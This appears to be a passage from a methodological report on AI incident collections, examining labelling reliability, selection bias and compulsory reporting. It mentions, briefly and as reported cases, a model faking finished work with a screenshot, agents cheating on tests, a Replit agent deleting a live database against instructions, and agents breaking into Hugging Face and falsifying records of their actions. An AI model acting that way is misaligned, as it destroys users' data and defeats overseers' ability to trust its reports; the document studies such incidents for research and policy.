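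AIAAIC, which stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", describes itself as an independent, open record of all of these, so a dispute about an ordinary algorithm could qualify. MIT's tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them again, so finding the same trend in both does not count as independent confirmation.

| Collection | Source of reports | What one record represents | Who labels it | Size |
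|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' searches, mostly of news | An event or episode with alleged harm or near harm | People | ID numbers up to 1,618 (July 2026), including some retired duplicates |
| OECD monitor | World news, through Event Registry | A group of articles about an incident or hazard | Language models | About 19,533 (December 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions and published reports, mostly news | An incident or controversy | People | Over 1,000 (undated) |
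| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | An incident from that database | A language model | 1,600 |

The AIAAIC figure is probably old, since it comes from an undated copy of AIAAIC's description on beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The MIT figure comes from MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

Many of the incidents in these collections are deliberate misuse. MIT reports that its model labels about half of the incidents as intentional, and that the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. A researcher who removes the intentional cases to study accidents relies on the model having labeled intent correctly.

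### Cases that resist classification

Some events are hard to define as incidents, even for careful editors. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents to find those that were difficult to handle under the database's rules. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm has no obvious end date, since some of the families' children went into foster care. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. The database has a single record for it, so it counts the same in a total as a chatbot telling a racist joke.

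Repeated incidents cause a similar problem. Several crashes may involve the same model of car, and a regulator may describe a dozen of them together without enough detail to tell them apart. A popular chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer. The database's editors proposed the label "variant" for a new event that involves the same system as an earlier incident, with similar causes and harm. This at least lets researchers count the repeats separately.

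For other events, it is hard to say who was harmed. In one record, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the editors included the event because of the possible damage to society.

Incident reports often leave out how a system worked. One of the coding schemes on the database's site handles this well by having coders mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage that supports it. A researcher can then exclude the potential causes and check whether a pattern remains. Other collections could easily copy this. But when Paeth and colleagues wrote, coders had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents. And because it classifies technical failures, it has no good category for a deepfake that worked as its maker intended.

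### How often coders agree

Two people who label the same incident will sometimes disagree, and some of their agreement will be luck. Inter-rater agreement corrects for the luck. The most common measures, Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, estimate chance slightly differently but have the same basic form:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the coders always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance. For labels with a natural order, such as severity, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 4 more heavily than one between 2 and 3.

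MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) shows how low agreement between reviewers can be. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of 10 types of harm in each. Their agreement score was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the risk level each system would have under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their differences and settled on a single set of labels, which MIT used to test eight language models.

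Several models matched or beat the reviewers' score on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. MIT asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the disagreements and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus matched or beat the human score on all five sets of labels, and MIT concluded that it was about as accurate as people.

That conclusion is premature. MIT tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to write them, though it plans to hold some incidents back in future tests. The comparison also favours the models. MIT scored the reviewers against each other, but the models against labels the reviewers had agreed on. Because each reviewer had helped choose those labels, each would probably match them more often than they matched the other reviewer's first attempt. A model that scores 0.31 could therefore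 be doing worse than either person. A score of 0.31 is also a poor standard. If two careful readers differ this much on severity, there is little reason to trust a chart of how severe AI harm has become.

### Harm to workers in two collections

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for harm to workers, both on the same day in August 2024. The monitor has a label for incidents that affect workers, and filtering by it for the United States since January 2023 gave 600 records. The AI Incident Database had no such filter, so Ledford searched its news reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death", read the matches, and kept 57 of the database's 721 incidents.

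The two sets suggest different problems. The monitor's records were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage, and many concerned copyright and the use of performers' likenesses. About 35% of them described future threats, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole. The 57 incidents from the database had already happened, and some involved hiring tools, warehouse work and software that sets people's shifts. The word "hiring" alone matched reports on 21 of them. A labour ministry might therefore start with actors' rights or with recruitment software, depending on which source it used.

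Some of this contrast arises because Ledford removed speculative harms and most deepfakes from the database's matches by hand but left the monitor's records as they were. The monitor's "workers" label also covers people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure at AI companies. Even without the future threats, the monitor would have about 390 records, nearly seven times as many as the database, from only 19 months in one country. The choice of collection clearly matters, but this comparison can't show how much. A cleaner test would apply one set of rules to both collections and check how many of the database's 57 incidents also appear in the monitor.

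### 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest study to combine these collections for one group of people. It covers 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The study excluded duplicates, purely speculative claims, and reports with too little detail to code.

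Two members of the team coded the incidents, settling disagreements by discussion. Each incident got one label for harm to the child, one for harm to wider society, and one for the "failure mode", meaning whatever most directly led to the harm. When a report described several failures, they recorded only the most direct one. The three worked examples show what this involves:

- Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The coders recorded sexualisation, caused by malicious use.
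- A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The coders recorded loss of life, caused by a design that encouraged overreliance or misled users about what the chatbot was.
- A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded loss of rights and freedoms, caused by an unreliable system.

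The most common harms to children were to their dignity and identity (475 incidents) and to their mental health (409). Loss of autonomy followed with 135, and physical harm with 85. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. For 112 incidents, the reports contained too little information to label the harm to the child.

| Group of failure modes | Incidents | Share | Largest single failure mode |
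|---|---|---|---|
| How organisations deployed, designed or governed the system | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Privacy leaks |

"Violation of contextual norms" means using a system in a setting where it breaks expectations about safety, consent or what is suitable for a child's age. Jiao and colleagues argue that filtering a model's outputs will not be enough, because deployment failures outnumber model failures by four to one. They recommend stronger age checks, proof of consent before a tool can depict a real person, and assessments designed for children before schools use a system.

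#### How reliable the labels are

To measure agreement, both coders separately labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. By the usual convention, a score above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about failure modes provisional.

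The alpha of 0.67 means that the coders disagreed about a third as often as they would have by chance. Two people assigning failure modes at random, in roughly the proportions the study found, would disagree on about 82% of incidents. The coders therefore disagreed on roughly 27%, or about 40 of the 150 incidents.

Many of those disagreements may not affect the main result. The coders had the most trouble separating norm violations from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both confusions fall within a single row of the table. The four-to-one ratio is therefore probably more reliable than the ranking of individual failure modes.

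The coders also used a yes-or-no "worst-case" flag when they could not confirm from a report that harm had fully occurred. Cohen's kappa for this flag was only 0.58. If half of the incidents had the flag, the coders would have disagreed on about one in five. They often disagreed about whether a report described confirmed harm or only a credible risk of it. The OECD uses this distinction to separate incidents from hazards.

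Even high agreement between the coders would not have shown that their labels were right. Both read the same news story, so if the journalist misunderstood the cause, both could choose the same wrong label.

About 86% of the incidents come from the OECD's monitor, so any flaw in its sorting carries over into the results. Norm violations peak in 2024 and 2025, but part of that peak may come from a change in the OECD's methods. In November 2024 it switched from older machine-learning methods to language models, and it is still relabelling earlier events.

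#### What the study can show about benchmarks

Jiao and colleagues did not run any safety benchmarks (standard tests that score a model's answers) or look up any scores, although their title suggests that the systems had passed such tests and then harmed children anyway. They write that a model "can pass every benchmark" and still cause severe harm, which may well be true. They also did not record which company made or deployed each system, so nobody can use their labels to match incidents with test results.

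The incidents show that some tests would miss some kinds of harm. A test that grades one answer at a time could pass every message in the Character.AI conversation and miss a dependence that grew over months. A test of image quality would not help a school assess the risk of fake nudes.

But these are limits of particular tests, and better tests could catch some of the same failures. For example, a chatbot that Snap put in an app popular with teenagers discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues call this mainly a norm violation rather than a model defect, but a benchmark could easily give a model a 13-year-old's profile and ask the same questions. The study's low count of model failures depends partly on how the coders separated norm violations from model defects.

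Incident collections also leave out failures that developers fix before release, and more careful coding could not add them. If a developer finds in testing that a model gives children dangerous advice and fixes it before release, there is no incident to record. Model failures could be only 15% of the total partly because benchmarks help developers prevent them. To test the title's claim, researchers would need to identify the model in each incident, find its benchmark scores from before the incident, and check whether models with better scores cause less harm for the same amount of use by children.

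### Comparing incidents that did and did not draw a response

Incident reports can help answer some questions even when nobody knows how common the incidents are. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept that the AI Incident Database is a biased sample and use it to study what happens after a harm becomes public. They compared similar incidents in the database to examine why some drew a response and others did not. This avoids the exposure problem because the comparison depends on how the recorded cases differ, not on how many went unrecorded.

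The database held 962 incidents in March 2025, and its editors had tagged responses to 48 of them. The tag was meant for official statements from the companies or people responsible, but Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found only five that fitted that description. The others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, or recorded what victims, parents and politicians had done. The five official statements contained promises to improve but almost no explanation of what had gone wrong, so engineers could learn little from them.

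Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system were about 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known were 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response. That is roughly 16 responses to 430 incidents in the first group and 14 responses to 90 in the second. Most of the unidentified cases were deepfakes. In Westfield, New Jersey, fake nude images of schoolgirls led to a police investigation, a parents' campaign and proposals for new laws. Police use of AI drew much less response, even after wrongful arrests.

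Richards and colleagues suggest that companies respond more seriously when they harm an organisation than when they harm users. The evidence is thin. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened an official investigation within a month of a different incident that harmed an organisation. Many things besides who was harmed could explain the difference.

The contrast between known and unknown culprits is based on more cases but is hard to interpret. When nobody can identify the culprit, any response has to come from someone else, so responses in the two groups are only partly comparable. A missing tag also doesn't prove that nobody responded, since the editors may not have found or tagged the report.

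Using a biased collection this way is safe only if a response doesn't help an incident get into the collection. A fatal Tesla crash is news whether or not Tesla comments, but a fake image passed around a school may reach a newspaper only once parents protest. If so, deepfake cases would seem to draw responses more often than they really do, because the collection would be missing the ones nobody protested about. Researchers could check by starting from a list that doesn't depend on the news, such as complaints to schools or police, and following each case forward.

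## How public accident records are selected

An AI accident can appear in a public collection only if somebody notices it, realises that an AI system was involved, writes it down and tells outsiders. A school deepfake, for example, may reach a newspaper only because parents protested. The people who run the collection then have to find the accident and decide that it fits their rules. The recorded accidents are therefore not a random sample, and a pattern among them may come from how they were selected.

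### Six filters

Some failures are hard to detect. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) mentions a model that METR asked to update a web app. Instead of doing the work, the model took a screenshot of a fake version. A busy customer might have glanced at the screenshot and accepted the job. Companies have found some incidents only by searching old logs.

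People may also notice the damage without connecting it to AI, or to the right AI (attribution). Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise this. If the attack had looked like the work of human hackers, it could have been listed as a data breach but not as an AI accident.

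Someone then has to record the accident. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public list of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In its own tests of companies' models, METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, but it listed only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

An accident record becomes public only if whoever holds it is willing to disclose it. Two of METR's 44 cases came from companies that shared them anonymously, so readers cannot connect those cases to a product.

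Once an accident has been reported, the people running a collection still have to find the report, a step called capture. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) searched in English for failures of AI agents and, for some events, relied on English summaries in the AI Incident Database. It could easily have missed an accident that only a Korean newspaper covered.

Finally, the event has to fall within the collection's scope. The registry leaves out ordinary classifiers that decide eligibility, so the algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would probably not qualify, although the AI Incident Database has a record of the scandal.

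Six filters in a row can turn a moderate difference in pass rates into a very large difference in the share of cases that reach the record. If one type of accident has an 89% chance of passing each filter, about half of its cases reach the record, compared with only 2% for a type with a 52% chance at each.

### How selection changes the mix

The make-up of a record depends on how many accidents of each type happen and how likely each type is to get through. Let n be the number of accidents of a type and p the chance that one of them reaches the record. For two types, A and B:

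share of A in the record = n_A p_A ÷ (n_A p_A + n_B p_B)

Suppose 1,000 AI accidents happen in a year. Of these, 100 are dramatic, such as a deleted database, and half of them reach the public record. The other 900 are quiet, such as a wrong figure in a report, and 2% of them reach it.

| | Accidents | Chance of reaching the record | Recorded | Share of all accidents | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
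| Dramatic | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10% | 74% |
| Quiet | 900 | 2% | 18 | 90% | 26% |

Anyone who set priorities from this record would spend about three quarters of the effort on a tenth of the accidents. (That might still be right if the dramatic ones do far more damage, but the record can't settle it.)

A bigger collection would not help. The formula can be rewritten in terms of odds:

odds of A in the record = true odds of A × (p_A ÷ p_B)

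Suppose that 100 AI accidents are dramatic and 900 are not, and that the chance of entering the public record is 50% for a dramatic accident and 2% for any other. The record would then contain 50 dramatic accidents and 18 others, a ratio of about 2.8 to 1, when the true ratio is 1 to 9. A record ten times as large would be just as biased if dramatic accidents were still 25 times as likely to enter it. A researcher who knew both probabilities could correct the bias by dividing each count by its probability, since 50 ÷ 0.5 is 100 and 18 ÷ 0.02 is 900, but nobody knows these probabilities for real AI accidents.

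### The Agent Incident Registry

The registry is useful for studying selection because it records how each event became public. It covers disclosures from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They required a retrievable source and a supporting quotation for each record, and set aside 52 leads that lacked such support.

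One person made the final decision on each label and a second person checked them all. The second person could see the first's labels, so there is no measure of how often two coders would agree independently. The team declares a conflict of interest because its employer sells security products for AI agents.

The registry separates realised harm from harm that someone has only shown to be possible. An example of realised harm is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, belongs in the second category because nobody documented a customer who lost data through it.

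In 380 of the records, the AI system itself took the action. In most of the others, it was the target of an attack, or a person acted on its output. Of the 380, 336 involve generative AI, and 81 of those (24%) involve realised harm.

It would be easy to read this as a 24% chance that a failure by an agent hurts someone. But across the whole registry, the share depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

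| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: something went wrong without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: a flaw in a product reported so that it could be fixed | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

A flaw that researchers report before anyone exploits it has usually harmed nobody. The overall share of records that involve harm therefore depends mostly on how much security researchers publish compared with how much the public hears about real accidents and attacks.

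A few publishers strongly affect the share of records that involve realised harm, which is 24% across all 336. One independent security research site is the main source for 75 records, none of which involves realised harm. Excluding them raises the share to 31%. The ten largest sources supplied 170 records, of which only 14 involve realised harm, and excluding all 170 raises the share to 40% (67 of 166). If these sources had published less, agents would have looked more dangerous even if they had behaved the same way. The 40% is no closer to a true rate than the 24%, since it only describes what a different group of publishers chose to report.

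#### Does autonomy cause harm?

Realised harm in the registry seems to rise steeply with an agent's independence. Among the 336 records, the share is 8% for assistants and also 8% for "copilots" that need a person's approval for important actions. It is 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This looks like strong evidence for keeping a person in control, until the records are split by how they became public. Each cell shows the records with realised harm out of the total:

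| Level of autonomy | Attacks and failures in real use | Reported flaws and demonstrations | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Needs approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Within each of the two middle columns, harm varies little with autonomy. Most of the rise in harm with autonomy comes from differences in the mix of disclosure classes. Reported flaws and demonstrations make up 92% of the records on assistants, but 44% of those on fully autonomous agents. In a separate check on the whole registry, Kumar and colleagues calculated that if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure classes, the harm shares would be 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

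This does not rule out autonomy as a cause either. If fully autonomous agents do fail more often in use, those failures will fill the first column, and a calculation that gives every level of autonomy the same mix will hide the difference. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how many tasks agents had carried out at each level and how risky those tasks were. Kumar and colleagues intend the registry for finding relevant cases and checking which kinds of failure simulated test suites leave out, and they don't claim to measure rates.

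### Studying only the accidents

Even a complete list of accidents would leave out everything that went well. Political scientists have argued over this problem for decades, because they often study rare events such as revolutions. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, criticised the habit of selecting on the dependent variable, which means picking only cases in which the outcome of interest occurred.

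Geddes's main example was economic growth. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing countries, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. The governments of all five had tightly controlled workers and unions, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. She scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger group that included slow-growing countries, many of which had also repressed workers, it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative.

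Readers of AI accident reports can easily mistake a common feature for a cause, because the reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 reports of deleted databases mention a password left in a configuration file. If 90% of uneventful sessions also had a password left in a file, its presence would not help anyone predict which sessions will end badly.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accepted the warning but doubted parts of Geddes's demonstration. Keeping only cases with a high outcome should usually make a real relationship look weaker. A case with little of the main cause enters the sample only if something else raised its outcome, so the main cause seems to matter less. In their illustration, the slope falls from 0.77 to 0.18, but Geddes had found a stronger relationship in the selected group. Collier and Mahoney suggested that growth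 might work differently in different kinds of country, and they questioned which countries she had included and how she had scored them.

Collier and Mahoney's argument suggests that collections of severe AI accidents can also understate the importance of oversight. If weak oversight makes accidents worse, well-supervised systems will appear in the collection only when something else went badly wrong. Collier and Mahoney also argue that studying each case more closely does not remove the bias. Process tracing can show what happened in the Hugging Face attack, but the attack may still be atypical.

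#### What accident cases can still show

The case-control study is epidemiologists' standard way to learn from cases chosen for their outcome. They collect people with a disease and similar people without it, then compare how many in each group had been exposed to the suspected cause. Early studies linking smoking to lung cancer used this design.

To study the deleted databases, a researcher might collect 60 sessions that ended in a deletion and 240 similar sessions that did not. If the agent could reach a stored password in 45 of the 60 and in 60 of the 240, the odds of a reachable password are 45 to 15 among the deletions and 60 to 180 among the others. The odds ratio is 3 ÷ ⅓ = 9. When deletions are rare, this means the risk of a deletion is about nine times as high when the agent can reach a password. The researcher can estimate this without knowing the overall deletion rate, even though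 deletions are far more common in her sample than among all sessions.

Selective reporting does distort the odds ratio if the suspected cause affects which deletions she hears about. If journalists are twice as likely to cover a deletion that involves an exposed password, a true odds ratio of 9 will appear as 18 in news reports. Public collections also contain no uneventful sessions, so she would need a company's help to find her 240. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases and found that some led to correct causal conclusions much more reliably than others.

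One good counterexample can refute a claim that something is necessary for harm, so testing such a claim needs no comparison group. An example is the claim that AI agents do harm only when an attacker tricks them. The registry has 87 records of realised harm without an attacker, and in 77 of them the agent itself acted. These cases don't have to be representative to refute the claim.

Evidence that a condition is necessary for harm requires more care, because the registry admits only events that involve at least one typical feature of agents, such as using tools or acting with delegated authority. If every harmful case has such a feature, the admission rule may be the only reason. But a condition that really is necessary is valuable to an engineer even if it is also common in safe sessions. For example, an engineer can stop an agent from deleting a database by removing its write access.

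### When more coverage looks like more danger

Newspapers pay more attention to AI in some years than in others, which can create a trend in the records even if the accidents don't change. In the invented example, suppose reporters become interested in quiet failures and the chance of recording one rises from 2% to 10%. The same 1,000 accidents now produce 140 records instead of 68, so a chart of the records would make it look as if AI accidents had doubled in a year.

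Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Mengesha and colleagues looked for records of American users having harmful conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the OECD's monitor had eight and 77. After they removed duplicates and articles that described no individual case, the monitor's totals fell to one for 2024 and three for 2025.

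Next they estimated the real numbers from usage statistics and figures published by OpenAI. Relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and harmful ones from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold, while the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Someone looking only at the databases would have thought chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

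The estimates are rough, and the most reassuring one is the weakest. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by OpenAI's own figures for how often its models respond badly to difficult conversations about suicide. They assumed that these figures held for every company's chatbots. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes from OpenAI's reported improvement, and would be wrong if other chatbots had improved less. Using rough guesses about the uncertainty, they estimated a probability of about 59% that use rose while harm per use fell.

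*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines news-reported incidents, lawsuits and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an incident index, and user numbers, messages, computing and business spending into a usage index. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The lead author works for a company that insures AI.

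Growing attention to AI inflates the news-based count, while journalists may lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine. The loss of interest probably matters much more. If so, some of the apparent improvement is not real. For none of it to be real, an incident's chance of being counted would have to have fallen about fivefold in two years. That is a big drop, but some drop was to be expected, because newspapers would not print 19 times as many stories about AI failures just because people used AI 19 times as much.

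### Estimating what is missing

#### Bounds

The most cautious correction is to estimate how much the unreported cases could change a result in the worst case. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend a method from the economist Charles Manski that gives a range instead of a single figure, with a wider range when a larger fraction of cases is unreported.

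For a simple share, the calculation takes one line. Suppose a share s of the recorded accidents is dramatic, and a fraction u of all accidents went unrecorded. At one extreme, none of the unrecorded accidents was dramatic. At the other, all of them were. The true share must lie between:

s × (1 − u) and s × (1 − u) + u

If s is 74% and only a fifth of accidents are unrecorded, the true share is between 59% and 79%. But in the invented example, 93% of accidents went unrecorded, so the bounds are 5% and 98%. That range includes the true value of 10% but excludes very few other values.

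These bounds need no assumption about what the missing accidents were like, but they do need the fraction that went unreported, which is unknown for AI accidents. It is often more useful to ask how many accidents could be missing before a conclusion fails. The claim that most accidents are dramatic is certain to hold only if less than about a third of accidents went unrecorded, which seems unlikely for any public collection of AI incidents.

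Bounds are more informative when researchers know how many cases are in doubt. In the registry, it was debatable for 113 records whether the agent had acted or merely been involved. Kumar and colleagues originally found that 33% of agents' actions led to realised harm. When they reassigned the disputed records to make this share as low or as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%. That range accounts only for disputed labels, not for accidents missing from the registry.

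#### The overlap of two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If few of the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many more fish. Two lists of accidents can serve as the two catches:

estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) ÷ number on both lists

If one list has 60 accidents, another has 40 and 12 are on both, the estimated total is 200. The lists have 88 different accidents between them, so an estimated 112 are on neither.

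This works only if both lists cover the same kinds of accident over the same period and someone matches the duplicates correctly. Being on one list must not make an accident more likely to be on the other. Every accident must also have a similar chance of being listed, or at least the accidents one list is more likely to include must not also be the ones the other is more likely to include.

Collections of AI accidents fail badly on the last two. Take the 1,000 invented accidents again and suppose that two collections work independently, each catching half of the dramatic ones and 2% of the quiet ones. Each list has about 68 accidents, and about 25 are on both. The formula gives a total of roughly 180 accidents instead of 1,000. The estimate is too low because both collections mostly catch dramatic accidents, so their lists overlap heavily and look more complete than they are.

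Splitting the accidents by type would solve this in principle, but here it works only for the dramatic ones, for which the formula gives the correct total of 100. The two lists would share fewer than one quiet accident on average, and usually none, in which case the formula can't estimate how many quiet accidents there were.

Public collections of AI accidents are far from independent. MIT's tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's monitor draws on many of the same news stories as the database's editors. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates, but they warn that these can't be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because their sources overlap and are not random samples. Lists kept by people with different reasons to notice an accident, such as an insurer's claims and a company's own logs, would be better for this, but matching them would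 require access to confidential records.

### Does compulsory reporting cure the bias?

A duty to report should help with disclosure, since a company could no longer stay quiet. It may also improve recording. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to describe the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm and the root cause, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final one within 60 days after the incident is resolved. New York's law sets a single deadline of 72 hours, while California's deadline also varies with severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

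These rules do less about the other filters. A company cannot report an accident that it hasn't noticed, or hasn't traced to its own model. Scope becomes a legal question, and a law can exclude as much as an editor does. (Minor road crashes can fall below a reporting threshold in the same way.)

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the attack on Hugging Face met that definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death, and did not apply. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer. It does not require actual harm, but it does require a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

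They thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and they doubted that the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe. (METR's investigators later found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception.) They also point out that the order is backwards, because a company must decide whether a model deceived it before it knows whether it has to report, and nobody can tell that without investigating. Even when a company has to report, it need send little more than a date and a short summary.

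California officials concluded that the attack fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make companies share lessons with other developers. The brief says that the public has learned of recent incidents from developers' own announcements, companies that AI agents broke into, independent researchers and government testers.

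GovAI recommends that the rules cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, a list of data that developers must keep, independent investigations of serious cases, and some legal protection for companies that report early. These recommendations go further than most proposals because they address attribution and recording as well as disclosure, but they do less to improve detection. Legal protection might help with detection, since a company that fears the consequences of finding an incident has a reason not to look for one. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report depends on what a risk assessment finds, and no rule says how thorough the assessment must be, companies gain by doing a poor one.

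Reports to regulators do not automatically become public. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities and that no one is required to combine or publish them, so researchers would still have to rely on the news. Compulsory reports that do become public can create a new bias. Kumar and colleagues cite a public database of data breaches whose managers warn that disclosure laws skew its contents towards the organisations those laws cover.

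#### What companies shared with METR

METR's 44 incidents show how little can come from companies' private reports, at least when sharing is voluntary. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Although the four companies were cooperating, only two of the 44 incidents came from their private reports:

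| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Shared anonymously by companies | 2 |

Nearly half the list comes from Anthropic's publications. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave, so ranking companies by this list would penalize Anthropic for being the most open.

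METR reports that no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs in any of the 44 cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or to catch.

#### What companies tell investors

Company filings offer a larger but unusual test of compulsory disclosure. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that could matter to investors, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. For 1,901 incidents, the comparison included filings that a company involved had made both before and after the event.

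They sorted incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk and checked whether the company involved had ever disclosed the relevant type. For 950 incidents (50.0%), the company had not disclosed it either before the incident or in its next filing. Alphabet, which owns Google, had already warned investors about the relevant type of risk when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. It had not done so when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and it added no warning afterwards.

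How often companies disclose a risk depends on who is harmed. They disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Company size doesn't explain the difference, because it is nearly as large within the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds. The share of incidents without a relevant disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies still disclosed almost no risks of harm to society.

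Matching by type favors the companies, because a general warning that AI might produce inaccurate answers counts as disclosure of the risk behind a specific accident. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This doesn't mean that they broke the law, since the rules require companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, not to list accidents. The low figure suggests that a compulsory record will reflect the purpose of the law behind it, but it doesn't show what a law written to record accidents would achieve.

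Allmendinger and colleagues also had to start from incidents already in public databases. Their comparison leaves out any accident that appeared in neither the news nor a filing, so it can't show how many accidents compulsory disclosure misses in total.

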